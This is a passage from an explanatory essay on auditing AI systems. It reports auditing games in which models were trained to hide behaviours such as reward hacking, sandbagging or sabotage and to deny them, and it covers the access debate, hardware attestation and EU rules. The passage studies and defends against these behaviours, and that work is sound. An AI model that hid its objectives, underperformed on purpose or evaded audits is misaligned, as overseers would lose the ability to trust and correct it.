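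The result is weak evidence that deeper access helps, because only four teams took part. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the API team one time in four. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the game does not show which of these they needed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same idea, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The hidden objective in the 2025 game was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of these behaviours and not to confess to it. The agent, running on Claude Haiku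 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time, and a language model judged whether any of them was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and write its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also write the beginning of the model's answers | 51.6% |
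| Also push the network's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three middle rows, another language model supplied each technique with a wide range of prompts. Without those prompts, the techniques did no better than chatting.

Sheshadri and colleagues class these three tools as black-box, because they don't require looking inside the network, and conclude that the agent did best with such tools. But an ordinary chat app offers none of the three, and the agent faced no hidden instructions, router or filter. The results are good evidence that auditors need more control over a model's input, but they don't show that answers from a consumer product would be enough.

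The results also don't show that access to the weights is useless. Tools that examined or altered the network's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, though they lowered it slightly on more resistant ones. Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible coding problems, and an internal tool revealed features related to competitive programming. Despite this strong clue, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also had no training data to search, unlike the teams in 2025.

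The UK AI Security Institute's own game shows that even human experts with extensive access can fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the investigators read transcripts, tried prompts and examined the networks' internal activity. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

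Training on one correct example was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had a hidden ability. With this access, the investigators could remove the underperformance more easily than they could identify which models had it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier task. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three to hide what they were doing.

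### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box auditor can also examine the weights and internal calculations, and can train the model further. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

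One objection to black-box audits is that the auditor can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Another is that nobody can try every input, so the results depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. Black-box tests can therefore find failures but can't establish that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

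Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for pandering. White-box access would let the auditor check whether the network's internal activity differs between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. If it did not, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. But a capable model's internal activity would almost always reflect such a plain statement, so this test would rarely rule out pandering. The auditor would then have to find out whether the model uses the information, which is much harder.

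*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box work. It argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The methods work on models of any design, and auditors can easily repeat the queries. Google went further when it lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

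Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the audit is clear. A black-box test is right for a school deciding whether to use Product B, provided it tests the product the school will use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but the Stanford comparison of APIs with apps shows that this depends on the channel tested. Testing the app can be difficult. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection, and warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated testing.

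Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to find causes. But the weights, which are what people often mean by deeper access, do not contain the router, rewriter or filters. If the fault is in the platform, the deployment records will usually be more useful than the weights.

### Checking a provider's explanation

Suppose Product B's provider announces that a faulty instruction to the rewriter caused the extra women. As the bouncer problem showed, fitting the outputs is only weak support for an explanation. To verify the provider's explanation, an investigator has to establish that the instruction has this effect, that the platform was using it at the time, and that nothing else was responsible.

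To test the effect by replication, outsiders need the exact wording, the settings, and a checkpoint they can still use. When xAI blamed three lines of Grok's instructions for its antisemitic posts, outsiders would also have needed the rest of the old instructions, the same version of Grok, and the threads it was answering. Even a perfect replication would have shown only that those lines could produce such posts.

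Hardware attestation can show which software and weights the platform was running. A processor that supports attestation computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs it with a secret key that even the server's owner can't read. The user's device can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a version auditors have examined. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. If the fingerprint also covered the system prompt, the rewriter and the filters, it would reveal unannounced edits to those too.

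Attestation does not help if nobody has examined the matching version, and it does not cover software that runs elsewhere. It also relies on trusting the processor's manufacturer. Nobody can create a genuine fingerprint after an incident, so the provider would need to have kept signed records from before it began.

On-site evaluators can look for other causes in the logs and deployment history. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors in secure rooms at the developer's offices, and cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Remote auditors could instead run their analyses through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They could also develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real ones. In each case, the public has to trust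 the evaluator as well as the provider. Financial auditing has rules for this, including confidentiality clauses and laws against conflicts of interest.

Providers have reason to refuse access because weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets and people could misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues reply that safeguards could reduce the risk to near the level companies already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Secrecy is easier to justify for filters, because someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can reword a request to get past it. That is a good reason not to publish the filter's rules, but a provider could still show them to an evaluator in confidence.

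The case for hiding system prompts is weaker, since Anthropic and xAI publish at least some of theirs. Even so, Neumann and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure offered customers a suggested prompt that tells the model to keep its rules secret because they are "confidential and permanent".

### What regulators can demand

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can have the model evaluated under Article 92, appoint independent experts, and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks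 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could help with attribution because the documentation required for models with systemic risk includes, where applicable, a description of how the software components feed into each other, which might cover a router or a rewriter. But the Commission can use the powers only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, so odd behaviour like GPT-5.5's goblins would probably not justify using them. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public might learn its conclusion without seeing the evidence.

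At least two official texts mention system prompts. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies to include the system prompt in the reports they send to the EU's AI Office about models with systemic risk. The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies meet a transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or other documentation. Neither text requires companies to publish their system prompts.

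### Responsibility and repair

Arguably, attribution should not matter for accountability. The provider chose the model, the rewriter and the filter, and sold them as one product, whether or not it tested them together. A user harmed by that product could not have chosen a different filter. If users had to prove which layer was at fault before the provider became responsible, a provider could protect itself by keeping the layers secret.

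This argument works best when one company controls everything. Several companies often share control, and Neumann and Singh point out that instructions from one can override those from another. Suppose a clinic instructs a chatbot to discuss medication doses, but a rule from the model's developer overrides that instruction and the chatbot refuses. A patient could reasonably hold the clinic responsible for the service, but the clinic would need to know about the developer's rule to correct the problem or pass the patient's claim on to the developer.

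Engineers also need to know which layer to change, because changing the rewriter's instructions would fix Product B but not Product C. Which layer causes a behaviour also determines whether that behaviour will carry over when the model is used elsewhere. If a textbook publisher licenses Model B without the rewriter, women will appear in only 10% of its doctor portraits, although half of the doctors in Product B's pictures are women. The publisher could not have learned this by testing Product B as a whole.

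Companies can sometimes suppress a behaviour without finding its cause. A provider that sees too many women in its doctor portraits can add an instruction to balance them, whatever produced the imbalance. This may be all that matters to the product's users, but the instruction covers only that product, just as OpenAI's goblin rule covered only Codex.
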